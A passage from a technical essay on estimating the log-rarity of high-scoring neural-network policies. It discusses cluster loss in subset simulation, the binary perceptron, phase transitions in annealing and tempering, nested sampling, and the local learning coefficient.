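Kanjilal and Bect compared this with ordinary subset simulation in 10,000 runs on Breitung's piecewise linear problem, where direct sampling gave a probability of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. With 500 particles per level, the ordinary method averaged 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, close to the direct estimate, but its typical (root-mean-square) error in a single run was 1.9 powers of ten, or 6.3 bits. The table gives this error in powers of ten for different numbers of particles.

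| Particles per level | Ordinary method | Two well-chosen regions | Two badly chosen regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.14 | 0.79 | 2.13 |
| 500 | 1.89 | 0.50 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.56 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| 4,000 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

The well-chosen regions put the two clusters on opposite sides of a diagonal line. They reduced the error with 500 particles to 1.7 bits and needed only about 6% more evaluations. A second division, at x₂ = 0, did about as well (an error of 0.51 with 500 particles) even though it cuts the main cluster in half. The smaller cluster does not exist where x₂ is negative, so the half of the main cluster on that side has no competing cluster. Losing the other half adds only one bit of error.

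The badly chosen regions came from dividing the space at x₁ = 0, which puts the whole main cluster in the same region as half of the smaller one. The particles in that region drift away from the smaller cluster as before. So the method works if the user already has a rough idea of where the clusters are. Kanjilal and Bect suggest asking engineers who know how a structure can fail. For a large network, few people would know in which directions the different kinds of strong policy lie, and the default of one region for each combination of signs would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ regions for 1,000 weights.

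Losing clusters is sometimes harmless. In another of Breitung's examples, the score grows with |x₁x₂|, so there are four equally important regions. Of 50 runs, 9 found all four, 29 found three, 11 found two and 1 found one. Breitung suspected that missing regions would make the method systematically underestimate the probability. Kanjilal and Bect found no such bias on a similar problem with a true probability of 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. The ordinary method with 1,000 particles averaged 1.44 × 10⁻⁶, with a typical error of 0.29 powers of ten. Separate thresholds for the four regions raised the error slightly, to 0.32, because each threshold then depended on fewer particles.

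Losing some of the regions does not make the estimate worse here, because splitting uses only the share of particles that survives each level. All four regions shrink at the same rate, so that share is the same whichever regions remain. The estimate gets worse when the lost cluster would have shrunk more slowly than the others, as with the walkers.

Reordering the ten neurons of a neural network's hidden layer, along with their connections, gives 3.6 million settings of the weights that compute the same policy. If reordering doesn't change the reference distribution, the copies have equal volumes at every level, so a run can lose all but one of them without biasing its estimate of the log-rarity.

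### The binary perceptron

In the binary perceptron, theory gives the number of solutions even though a Markov chain could hardly move between them. The model has n weights, each +1 or −1, and m random constraints. In the symmetric version, a constraint is a list g of n standard normal numbers, and a setting w of the weights satisfies it if

|g₁w₁ + … + g_nw_n| ≤ κ√n,

where κ sets how strict the constraints are. In the original version, the weighted sum must be at least κ√n, which means that the perceptron has to give each of m random inputs the correct label.

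In the symmetric version, for a fixed setting of the weights, the weighted sum divided by √n is a standard normal number. Each constraint therefore holds with probability p, the chance that such a number lies between −κ and κ. The average number of solutions is 2ⁿ × pᵐ, and the log-rarity is m × log₂(1/p). At κ = 1, p is 0.683, so each constraint adds 0.55 bits to the log-rarity. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 constraints, the log-rarity is about 551 bits, and the average number of solutions is roughly 2⁴⁴⁹. *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (Perkins and Xu, 2021) proved, under a technical assumption, that the logarithm of the actual number of solutions stays close to the logarithm of this average, so the average is a reliable guide here.

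In the original version, the average number of solutions can be far larger than the typical number. At κ = 0, each random label halves the average, so 1,000 weights and 900 labels give an average of 2¹⁰⁰ solutions. But as n grows, solutions typically exist only up to about 0.833 labels per weight, a value that physicists predicted in 1989 and mathematicians recently proved. Nearly every instance with 900 labels therefore has no solution, and the average comes entirely from a few rare instances. Similarly, when splitting runs rarely find the main cluster, the average estimate across runs can be far larger than the typical one.

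Perkins and Xu also proved that a typical solution of the symmetric version is isolated, meaning that every other solution differs from it in at least a fixed fraction of the weights. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, October 2026) extended this to the original version and to any positive number of constraints per weight. Except in similarly rare instances, the share of solutions that have another solution within that distance is at most e^(−c√n), where c is a positive constant.

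Gong and Li explain the isolation by counting the constraints that a solution only just satisfies, of which there are about √n. Every constraint involves every weight, so flipping one weight changes all the sums and may break any of these constraints. In the example with 1,000 weights and 1,000 constraints, a single flip breaks about 18 constraints on average and breaks none about once in 70 million attempts. Flipping more weights gives more combinations to try but breaks more constraints, and the second effect outweighs the first until the number of flips is a substantial fraction of n.

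A chain of small moves that starts at a typical solution is therefore stuck there, and lowering the threshold may not free it. *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019) extends the frozen structure to any finite temperature, with the number of broken constraints as the energy, based on a calculation of how pairs of solutions are spread out. Annealing could then run into separate clusters well before it reaches perfect solutions.

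Even so, efficient algorithms find solutions when there are few enough constraints per weight, though *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2023) notes that they fail when there are many. The explanation from statistical physics is that these algorithms find rare, dense regions where solutions have many neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that, at low constraint densities, the symmetric version has a cluster of solutions connected by single flips that spans almost the whole space but contains an exponentially small fraction of the solutions. For the original version with normally distributed inputs, Gong and Li combine their theorem with an earlier one to show that any reliable algorithm finds atypical solutions if its output changes little when the inputs change slightly.

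For log-rarity, this means the policies a learning algorithm finds may be a poor sample of the strong policies. If all the particles in a splitting run ended up in a dense region, they would move easily and appear to mix well, but the estimate could leave out nearly all the volume of strong policies. The perceptron is an extreme case, with two-valued weights and random constraints. Solutions may be much better connected in networks with continuous weights and structured data.

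### Restarts, long jumps and adaptive sampling

The simplest remedy is to repeat the run. Twenty independent runs with 500 particles have only a 0.7% chance of all missing the walkers. One run with 10,000 particles has the same chance and takes about the same amount of computation, but separate runs let one compare results. If most runs give 37.6 bits and a few give 29, that is a clear sign of separate clusters. To combine the runs, one should average the probabilities and then take the logarithm. Averaging the bits instead gives about 35.7 however many runs there are, which is almost 5 bits too high.

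Agreement between runs is weaker evidence. If walkers had made up only one in ten million of the policies at the first metre, all twenty runs would almost certainly have missed them and agreed on the sliders' figure.

Niching importance sampling, the 2026 method of Kinnear and DiazDelaO, makes the restarts avoid regions that earlier runs have found. It uses a test with a single extra evaluation. Two points x and y count as belonging to the same region if

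score((x + y)/2) ≥ min(score(x), score(y)),

so a dip at the midpoint suggests a valley between them. Each new search rejects any point that passes this test with a representative of an earlier search. The program then runs Markov chains from the rare points it has found, fits a mixture of simple distributions to the results, and draws weighted samples from the mixture to estimate the probability. The weights correct the proportions of the known clusters, which the chains alone would get wrong.

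Kinnear and DiazDelaO describe the search stage as a heuristic exploration. The search found all four regions of the valley problem, some more than once. It might do badly on neural networks. The midpoint between two reordered copies of a good network is usually a poor network, so the search could spend all its time on millions of equivalent clusters.

Their earlier branching method uses the same midpoint test to divide the space during the run and then gives each part its own levels. On the piecewise linear problem, it found the main region in more runs than the ordinary method did. Adding 48 inputs that had no effect on the score reduced the advantage but did not remove it.

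Long-range moves in the Markov chain can carry particles between clusters. A move that redraws the whole policy can turn a slider into a walker, but only one attempt in 2 million would produce a walker that covers the first metre. Wider random steps are similarly unlikely to succeed. Parallel tempering exchanges policies between chains at different temperatures, which lets a particle reach another cluster by passing through weaker policies. A jump designed to connect two known clusters would correct their proportions. The easiest jumps to design use known symmetries, such as reordering neurons, but they connect equal clusters, and losing one of them does not bias the estimate.

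Adaptive importance sampling replaces the chain with several bell curves that move and change shape as the threshold rises. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) tests a version of this on a problem with four separate regions and a true probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The method found all four regions with four bell curves, while a rival adaptive method found only two. Its typical relative error was 4.5% with 200 samples per bell curve in each round. When the method used only two bell curves, they settled on the most probable points and the error rose to 34%.

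The user therefore has to supply at least as many bell curves as important clusters. Helal and Elvira's test problems with several regions had only two inputs, and their tests with up to 100 inputs used a single region. A policy network can have thousands of weights, and the user doesn't know how many clusters there are.

None of these remedies can show that a run has found every cluster. If the program evaluated no weaker relatives of a group of strong policies, its output would have been the same without that group. Searching longer helps find such a group only if it is large enough, or has enough weaker relatives, for the search to come across it. Missing a cluster always leaves out part of the true volume, which makes strong policies look rarer than they are, so the guarantees available for log-rarity are one-sided.

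## Narrow passages and sudden drops in volume

Splitting and annealing can fail even when the strong policies form a single connected region. The volume may drop so sharply between one score and the next that passing a single level is almost as hard as solving the whole problem. Even if every level is easy to pass, the region above one of them may contain a passage so narrow that the Markov chain rarely gets through.

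### One step of 40 bits

Suppose a maze has 40 forks in a row, each with one correct turn, and a wrong turn ends the episode. A policy consists of 40 two-way choices, and the reference distribution sets each one by a fair coin toss, so one policy in 2⁴⁰ (1.1 trillion) reaches the exit. If only the exit earns a reward, there are no intermediate levels, and splitting amounts to random sampling. A run with 1,000 particles has about one chance in a billion of including a policy that reaches the exit.

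Partial credit splits the same 40 bits into 40 steps of one bit each. Let the score k be the number of forks a policy passes before its first mistake. Half of all policies pass the first fork, half of those pass the second, and so on. With 1,000 independent particles at each level, the squared relative error is about 40/1,000, so the relative error is about 20%. The run draws 20,500 policies, whereas random sampling would need about 27 trillion for the same accuracy.

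The work splitting requires therefore depends more on its largest step than on the total log-rarity. With 1,000 particles, a ten-bit step leaves one survivor on average and none in 38% of runs. Even a step with a survival rate of 1 in 41 (5.4 bits) adds as much squared error as 40 one-bit steps. Splitting still saves work on the smaller steps. If 20 one-bit steps come before a 40-bit step, splitting gets through the 20 with few draws and then needs about a trillion for the last step, while random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ for all 60 bits.

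When a run fails at such a step, it usually returns zero. Dean and Dupuis point out that high variance does limited damage in classic splitting, because a particle's weight cannot exceed one. Importance sampling has no such limit, so a few very large weights can ruin an estimate.

A large drop in volume between two close scores is harmless if some policies score in between. Suppose a policy in the maze scores 0.001 for each fork and another 100 for reaching the exit. Policies rank in the same order as with partial credit, so levels chosen during the run are the same. The problem arises when a huge number of policies have exactly the same score. *Nested Sampling Methods* (2021) describes such plateaus as extreme phase transitions, by analogy with the sudden expansion of water as it turns to steam.

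### Passages that the chain rarely finds

Consider a robot whose policy has 32 yes/no decisions. The first two set the gaits of its left and right legs. The robot reaches the current level if the two gaits match, or if the next 20 decisions are all yes, which keeps it upright even when the gaits differ. Slightly more than half of all policies reach this level, so its survival rate is easy to estimate.

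The chain flips one decision at a time, so it must pass through a mismatched policy to change both gait decisions. It can do this only from a matched policy with 20 yes decisions in a row, and only one matched policy in a million has them. Even then, it has to pick one of the two gait decisions out of 32, and then flip the other before it flips the first one back. A complete change of gait takes about 34 million moves on average. The chain still accepts about 94% of its proposals, because it can flip the other 30 decisions freely, so a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether the gait ever changes.

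Conductance measures how severe such a bottleneck is. *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* (Woodard, Schmidler and Huber, 2009) defines the conductance of one part of the region as the probability that a chain inside it leaves at the next step, plus the probability that a chain outside it enters. Both probabilities are calculated for a chain that has reached its long-run distribution. For the policies with "yes" for both legs, each is about 1 in 17 million, so the conductance is about 1 in 8 million. The spectral gap, which determines how fast a chain approaches its long-run distribution, can't exceed the conductance of any part, so finding one part with very low conductance is enough to prove that the chain mixes slowly.

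The slow chain does harm only at later levels, because here the 1,000 particles come from independent draws and about half have each gait. Discarding and copying particles shifts these proportions slightly at every level, and only a chain that mixes can restore them. After 40 one-bit levels unrelated to gait, each gait's share has typically drifted by about 12 percentage points. If only one gait can pass the next level, the estimate of that level's survival rate is off by about 24%, compared with 3% for independent particles.

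The problem is worse when several levels depend on a feature that the chain cannot change. Suppose there are 1,024 styles of movement with thin passages between them, and each of the next ten levels eliminates half of the remaining styles. The particles keep the styles of the original draws, and only one draw in 1,024 has the style that survives all ten levels. The ten levels, each of which looks like an easy one-bit step, therefore amount to one ten-bit step, and 38% of runs again lose every particle. If the moves changed nothing, splitting would be naive Monte Carlo with the original 1,000 draws.

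Poor mixing can cause errors even without an obvious bottleneck. Yallup (2026), in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, tested nested sampling on a single bell curve in 100 dimensions, with a fixed number of moves per replacement. The estimate of ln Z was 0.66 nats too high, mainly because the moves mixed poorly. The same error would make strong policies look about one bit too common, whereas losing a cluster makes them look too rare.

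### When the typical score jumps

Annealing has a further problem, because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose the maze pays k²/40 for passing k forks, so a perfect policy still scores 40 but the later forks are worth more than the early ones. Each extra fork halves the volume. At low inverse temperatures, the tilt towards high scores does not make up for this, and most policies still fail within the first few forks. At β = ln 2, or about 0.693, the factor exp(40β) is exactly 2⁴⁰, which makes up for the rarity of a perfect policy. The typical policy changes abruptly around this point:

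| β | Tilted policies that pass more than 20 forks | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15% | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 4% | 1.7 |
| 0.693 | 59% | 22.8 |
| 0.8 | 99% | 38.6 |
| 1.0 | over 99.99% | 39.5 |

At the critical β, the mean score is 22.8, but fewer than 2% of policies score between 10 and 30. The policies form two groups, one that fails almost at once and one that gets nearly to the exit. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, and steam and water coexist at the boiling point in the same way. *Nested sampling for physical scientists* (2022) explains that changing the inverse temperature cannot lead smoothly from steam to water, even in principle, because both exist at the same temperature.

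To get from one population to the other, a chain has to pass through policies that fail about halfway. At the critical β, these are about 1,000 times less common than policies that fail at the first fork, but a chain will still get across if it runs long enough. With 400 forks and a score of k²/400, they are about 2¹⁰⁰ times less common, and a chain of small moves will not get across in any practical amount of time.

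A run with rising β therefore tends to stay with the early failures after β has passed 0.693. A run that starts from a perfect policy and lowers β tends to stay near the exit for too long. Suppose the rising run jumps at β = 1 and the falling run at β = 0.6. In thermodynamic integration, the rising run underestimates the area under the mean score by 12.3 nats, which gives a perfect policy a log-rarity of 57.8 bits instead of 40. The falling run overestimates the area by 3.1 nats, which gives 35.5 bits.

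The 22-bit disagreement at least reveals the problem. A rising run by itself shows only a curve with a steep section in the wrong place. Adding temperatures would not correct this, because the chain would still be averaging scores over the wrong population, and the extra temperatures would only make that average more precise.

Methods that reweight samples from one temperature to the next have the same problem, because they need neighbouring distributions to overlap. *Nested sampling for materials* (2012) notes that at a first-order transition this overlap vanishes as the system grows, so the estimated ratio of the two normalizing constants has an enormous error. Annealed importance sampling remains unbiased, but nearly all of its average comes from the rare runs that cross the transition early.

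Yallup tested this on a wide bell curve, the slab, with a much narrower one, the spike, at its centre. The spike contributed 90% of Z and the slab 10%. Annealing with resampling, using 1,000 particles, underestimated ln Z by about 2.3 nats in 10, 50, 200 and 500 dimensions. Runs that found only the slab would give this error, because ln 0.1 is about −2.3.

A user would have seen no sign of the error in the output. Repeated runs agreed to within about 0.05 nats. The effective sample size per unit of computing was five to seven times larger than for the threshold-based method that got the right answer, because effective sample size measured only how evenly the weights were spread over the slab.

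*Inference for Trans-dimensional Bayesian Models with Diffusive Nested Sampling* (2014) describes the same kind of slab and spike, and notes that it causes trouble for annealing estimates of Z even when sampling the final distribution is not a problem. The drop in volume can be as large as the one in the maze. In a ten-dimensional test in *Unbiased and Consistent Nested Sampling via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2018), the transition came when about 10⁻¹² of the volume remained (roughly 39 bits), and the temperature-based method performed exceptionally poorly.

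### Swapping policies between temperatures

Parallel tempering runs a chain at every temperature simultaneously and lets neighbouring chains exchange policies. If the chain at β₁ has a policy with score x₁, and the chain at a higher β₂ has one with score x₂, they swap with probability

min(1, exp[(β₂ − β₁)(x₁ − x₂)]).

A swap that moves the better policy to the higher β always goes ahead. In the maze, if the chain at β = 0.65 has a policy that fails at once and the chain at 0.70 has a perfect one, they swap with probability e⁻², or 14%. Swaps let a policy stuck in one peak move down to a low β, where the barriers are lower, cross to another peak, and return. The normalizing constants cancel out of the swap rule. Simulated tempering, a related method in which a single chain moves up and down the temperatures, requires good estimates of these constants first because they don't cancel.

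Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions*, prove when this works. Divide the space into J peaks and use K+1 temperatures. Their lower bound on the spectral gap of parallel tempering is

γ^(J+3) × δ² × G_hot × G_within / (2¹² (K+1)⁴ J³).

G_within is the smallest spectral gap of any chain confined to a single peak, and G_hot is the gap for movement between peaks at the lowest β. δ measures the overlap between the distributions at neighbouring temperatures. γ measures how much of a peak's probability remains as β falls, and equals 1 for peaks that are mirror images. If none of these quantities shrinks exponentially as the problem grows, and J and K don't grow too fast, the mixing time grows only polynomially.

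The bound is far too loose for choosing how long to run a program. For two equal peaks and ten temperatures, with every other quantity at its ideal value of 1, it allows a gap as small as 1 in 330 million. It is useful for separating tasks where tempering scales well from those where it may not. Woodard and colleagues use it to prove fast mixing for mixtures of bell curves of equal width, among other examples.

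*Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) addresses a gap in the theory of simulated tempering. No earlier bound was polynomial in the dimension, the separation of the components and log(1/ε) all at once, where ε is the required accuracy. Some bounds applied only to a fixed separation, and others grew polynomially with 1/ε instead of log(1/ε).

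When the typical score jumps, tempering can take exponential time however the temperatures are chosen. The standard example is the three-colour Potts model, in which each of n sites has one colour and a configuration scores one point for every pair of sites that match. At low β, each colour covers about a third of the sites. At β = 4 ln 2/n, these configurations coexist with others in which one colour covers two thirds of the sites and the other two cover a sixth each. Bhatnagar and Randall (2015), in *Simulated Tempering and Swapping on Mean-Field Models*, prove that parallel and simulated tempering both have mixing times at least exponential in n at this β, for any set of temperatures whose number grows polynomially in n.

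An exponential factor can still be small for moderate n. To get from one kind of configuration to the other, a chain has to pass through states with about half the sites in one colour and a quarter in each of the others. Counting the configurations shows that these states are rarer by a factor of about exp(0.00113n), which is only 3 for 1,000 sites but 80,000 for 10,000 and 10⁴⁹ for 100,000.

With two colours (the Ising model), the proportions move away from one half gradually as β rises, and ordered and disordered states do not coexist. Tempering then mixes in polynomial time if the number of temperatures grows with n. If that number stays fixed, neighbouring distributions stop overlapping as n grows, and mixing takes exponential time again.

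Tempering can even slow sampling down. Bhatnagar and Randall restricted the three-colour model to configurations in which the first colour is at least as common as the second, and the second at least as common as the third. At some temperatures, an ordinary Metropolis chain on this restricted space is exponentially faster than tempering. This contradicts the common belief that adding temperatures slows sampling by at most a modest factor.

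Woodard and colleagues attribute the slow mixing to the narrowness of some peaks. They define the persistence of a peak as its probability at a given β divided by its probability in the final distribution, capped at 1. (They temper the whole density, which is the same as tilting a uniform reference distribution with the log density as the score.) For two equally weighted bell curves in M dimensions with standard deviations of 6 and 5, the narrower one has half of the probability at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it has only about 4% when M = 35, and about 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁹ when M = 1,000. Adding intermediate temperatures does not help, because the narrow peak has too little probability for the chain to find it at low β, and the barrier is too high to cross at high β.

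*Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing* warns that a narrow peak can remain undiscovered even when the hottest chain mixes well and swaps are frequent, which are the two things users normally check. The paper suggests that finding very narrow peaks at unknown locations is NP-complete, in which case every other sampling method would fail on the same problems.

One remedy is to connect the distributions by a different path. Bhatnagar and Randall's "entropy dampening" divides each configuration's weight by a power of the number of configurations with the same colour counts, so that colour counts shared by many configurations lose their advantage at low β. They prove that this gives polynomial time for the Ising model with a bias towards one colour. They report the same result for three colours in their abstract, but write in the body of the paper that the technique does not seem to extend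 immediately. Entropy dampening resembles the Wang–Landau correction for volume. It requires the number of configurations with each set of colour counts, which a formula gives for the Potts model, but the corresponding volumes for policies are what the user is trying to estimate.

### Why thresholds can pass a jump

*Nested Sampling for General Bayesian Computation* (Skilling, 2006) argues that hard thresholds avoid these jumps altogether. In annealing at inverse temperature β, typical policies are those for which one more point of score reduces the volume by β nats. This works if each additional point reduces the volume by more nats than the last. In the maze with squared rewards, each additional point reduces it by fewer nats, because every fork halves the volume but later forks add more to the score. No value of β makes policies that fail at fork 20 typical, so annealing has to jump over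 them.

Splitting and nested sampling instead track their progress by the volume that remains. Squaring k does not change the ranking, so a run goes through the same 40 one-bit steps and ends with the same error of about 20%. *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) gives the same reason for the robustness of nested sampling. Skilling adds that when there are three phases, annealing can miss one entirely. Supercooled steam may turn straight into ice, and superheated ice straight back into steam, without the run passing through water. A threshold run would pass through all three phases and record their volumes.

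In the Potts model, for example, configurations with half the sites in one colour and a quarter in each of the others are atypical at every temperature when n is large. But they are typical of the configurations above a threshold set at their score, because most of the volume above a threshold lies just above it, and no other colour counts with that score have as many configurations. In *Nested sampling for Potts models*, Murray, Ghahramani and colleagues therefore propose nested sampling as a robust alternative to annealing. The key requirement is that the program can draw uniformly from the configurations above the threshold.

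Meeting that requirement is often the hard part. Skilling expected exploring the region above a hard threshold to be as difficult as exploring a tilted distribution, but experience has been less encouraging. *Nested Sampling* (2026) calls this step a central challenge, and according to Yallup, general-purpose nested sampling has seen limited use beyond about 100 dimensions. Efficient moves in large spaces follow the gradient of the distribution. With a hard threshold, every policy above the threshold keeps its ordinary reference weight, so the gradient contains no information about the score.

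Yallup's alternative softens the edge by giving policies above the level s an extra weight of (score − s)² and those below it zero weight. The weight falls smoothly to zero at the edge, which gives the moves a gradient to follow, while the level still rises steadily. On the slab and spike, the estimates of ln Z were within about 0.2 nats of the true value in up to 500 dimensions.

With soft thresholds, the number of levels grows in proportion to the dimension, while with annealing it grows in proportion to the square root of the dimension. On a single bell curve in 10,000 dimensions, where the volume has no sudden drops, annealing was more accurate, with an average error of −0.12 nats compared with −0.89 for soft thresholds. Using more levels also gives the proportions of weight on separate peaks more chances to drift. On two equal peaks in ten dimensions, with no crossing between them, annealing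 left 51% of the weight on one peak, with a spread of 2 percentage points over three runs. Soft thresholds left 49%, with a spread of 24 points.

The test with the slab and spike also favoured thresholds because the spike was at the centre of the slab, so particles that climbed the slab were heading towards it. If the spike had been elsewhere, at least one particle would have had to land on it before the threshold rose above the slab, just as a run needs an early walker in that cluster to avoid losing it. Skilling concedes that a tiny region with an enormous likelihood could always remain undiscovered, and that no criterion based on sampling can rule this out.

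A run that gets past the jump must still explore the region beyond it. *Neural Transport Nested Sampling* (Yallup and Handley, 2026) trains a neural network during the run to propose moves for a cluster of 55 atoms. The Metropolis rule corrects each proposal, so a poor network doesn't change the target distribution, but a limited number of moves still leaves an error. Yallup and Handley recommend varying the number of moves to see whether the answer changes. One run gave Z at every temperature. Its estimate of the rise in ln Z between β = 0.6 and β = 1 was 147.5 ± 0.4 nats, while thermodynamic integration gave 148.8 ± 0.4. Yallup and Handley describe the results as in agreement, although the difference of 1.3 nats (1.9 bits) is more than twice the combined standard error.

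It is unclear how often neural networks have such jumps. Yallup looked for them in small classifiers with 528 to 1,280 weights on five standard datasets, using the log-likelihood of the training data as the score, and found none. Annealing and soft thresholds also agreed to within 0.6 nats when used to compare two versions of each network. But a smooth log-likelihood suits annealing, and an agent's return may rise much more abruptly when a policy acquires an essential skill.

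## The local learning coefficient and how volume shrinks near a strong policy

In a network with continuous weights, the weight settings that match the best policy exactly usually have zero volume, so log-rarity grows without limit as the allowed regret goes to zero. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast log-rarity grows near a particular policy. Estimating λ requires only small changes to weights that training has already found, so it can be done in networks far too large for splitting.

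*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the coefficient from a quantity that Sumio Watanabe defined for whole models in 2001. Both quantities belong to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Lau and colleagues apply the coefficient to the loss of a trained network, but the definition is the same for regret.

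Let w* be a set of weights with the lowest regret in some small ball around it. The excess regret of any other weights in the ball is their regret minus that of w*. If V(ε) is the volume of the weights in the ball with excess regret below ε, then as ε goes to zero

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is a rational number, the multiplicity m is a positive integer, and c is a constant. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ.

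Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves λ and m unchanged. Such a change stretches volumes near w* by a factor between two fixed limits, so it changes only c. Replacing the reference distribution also changes only c, provided its density near w* stays positive and smooth. The log-rarity of a threshold can therefore differ by hundreds of bits between two reference distributions that give the same λ.

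### Points, crosses and ellipsoids

Suppose a policy has two weights, which the reference distribution draws uniformly between −1 and 1, and its excess regret is w₁² + w₂². The weights with excess regret below ε fill a circle of radius √ε and area πε. The square of possible weights has area 4, so V(ε) = πε/4. Here λ and m are both 1.

If the excess regret is w₁²w₂² instead, it is below ε when the product of the two weights, ignoring signs, is below √ε. By symmetry it is enough to look at the unit square, where both weights lie between 0 and 1. If w₁ is below √ε, every w₂ qualifies. Otherwise w₂ must be below √ε/w₁. Adding up the two parts gives

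V(ε) = √ε + ∫ (√ε/w₁) dw₁ = √ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)),

where the integral runs from √ε to 1. For small ε the logarithm dominates, so λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

| Excess regret below | Log-rarity for w₁² + w₂², in bits | Log-rarity for w₁²w₂², in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.0001 | 13.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.000001 | 20.3 | 7.0 |

The second function leaves much more volume because its regret is zero along both axes, while the first function's regret is zero only at a single point. On either axis, away from the point where they cross, only one of the two weights affects the regret to leading order, and λ is 1/2 and m is 1. The logarithm comes from the crossing point.

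For any product of even powers, take 1/(2k) for each weight raised to the power 2k. The smallest of these values is λ, and m is the number of weights that share it. In Lau and colleagues' example, w₁²w₂⁴, the values are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is 1/4.

Other functions first need a change of coordinates that turns them into such a product. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees that such a change exists for any analytic function, meaning a function that equals its own power series near every point. If the new coordinates multiply volumes by the h-th power of a coordinate, that coordinate contributes (h+1)/(2k). For w₁² + w₂², setting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ gives u₁²(1 + u₂²) and multiplies areas by u₁. Here h = 1 and k = 1, so λ is again 1.

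When d weights each have a best value and the excess regret grows with the square of the distance from those values, the weight settings with excess regret below ε fill an ellipsoid. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2. A policy with 1,000 such weights has a λ of 500. If changing 900 of them slightly had no effect on the policy's behaviour, λ would be 50.

Real networks lie in between, and their exact λ is rarely known. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives a formula for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged, so each neuron has one free direction. With d inputs, p outputs and K hidden neurons, λ is typically K(d + p − 1)/2, as long as the hidden layer is not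 too wide. For example, a network with 20 inputs, 10 outputs and 5 hidden neurons has 150 weights, and its λ is typically 72.5 instead of 75, which is half the number of weights. Special solutions, such as those in which some neurons duplicate others, can have a lower λ.

Like a log-rarity measured over weights, λ depends on how the architecture turns weights into behaviour, so a low λ does not mean that a behaviour is simple in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1 that outputs w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The lookup table, at w = 0, has a λ of 1/16, lower than the simple function's 1/2 at w = 1, because moving w slightly away from zero hardly changes w⁸.

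### Bits per halving

Halving ε multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so each halving of the excess regret adds about λ bits of log-rarity:

log₂[V(ε)/V(ε/2)] ≈ λ.

When m is greater than 1, the logarithm makes the volume shrink slightly less with each halving of ε than it would if m were 1. For w₁²w₂², halving ε reduces the log volume by 0.36 bits at ε = 0.01 and by 0.44 bits at ε = 10⁻⁶, and the reduction approaches 0.5 bits very slowly as ε gets smaller.

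The coefficient also predicts how splitting slows down near w*. Suppose every particle has reached that neighbourhood and each level keeps half of them. Each level then adds one bit and multiplies the excess regret by 2^(−1/λ), a reduction of 1.4% when λ is 50 and 0.14% when λ is 500. In nested sampling with 1,000 particles, each bit takes about 693 steps, so halving the excess regret takes about 34,700 steps when λ is 50.

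Splitting can also measure λ as the number of bits recorded between ε and ε/2. When splitting replaces the worst particle at each step, the standard error with N particles is √(λ/(N ln 2)), which is 0.27 for λ = 50 and N = 1,000. This formula assumes independent draws at every level, which are hard to get in a large network.

### Mean regret under the tilted distribution

A cheaper method uses the relation behind thermodynamic integration, which connects a normalizing constant to a mean score. Let Z(β) here be the average of exp(−β × excess regret) over the ball around w*, with everything outside it counted as zero. If m is 1, adding up the contributions from each level of excess regret gives

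Z(β) = ∫ e^(−βε) dV(ε) ≈ c × Γ(λ + 1) × β^(−λ)

for large β, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Taking logarithms, ln Z(β) is a constant minus λ ln β. The mean excess regret under the tilted distribution is minus the slope of ln Z(β), so

β × mean excess regret ≈ λ.

The constant c disappears when we take the slope. Each well-determined weight adds 1/(2β) to the mean excess regret. Furman and Lau (2024) note in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that if the loss is treated as an energy, λ is the specific heat at low temperature.

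When m is greater than 1, β times the mean excess regret converges slowly to its limit. For w₁²w₂² on the unit square, it is 0.41 at β = 10,000 and 0.44 at β = 1,000,000, while the true value is 0.5. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) uses the same function to test estimators and also sets a target below 1/2.

Differentiating again shows that β² times the variance of the regret also tends to λ. This version, which Cai credits to Imai (2019), can be computed without knowing the regret of w*.

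### Sampling with a pull towards the starting weights

Lau and colleagues estimate the mean excess regret with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts down the gradient of the regret. The walk starts at w*, and each step changes the weights w to

w − (η/2) × [β × gradient of regret + γ × (w − w*)] + √η × ξ.

Here η is the step size and ξ is a fresh draw of standard normal noise for every weight. The term with γ pulls the walk back towards w*, in place of a hard boundary around the ball. After discarding the early steps, one multiplies β by the difference between the average regret along the walk and the regret of w*. (Lau and colleagues write nβ for what is β here, where n is the number of training examples, and set the product to n/ln n.)

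The pull has the same effect as a Gaussian reference distribution centred on w* with variance 1/γ, and its strength affects the answer. Take a single weight with excess regret ½a(w − w*)², where a is the curvature. Its contribution to the estimate is

½ × βa/(βa + γ).

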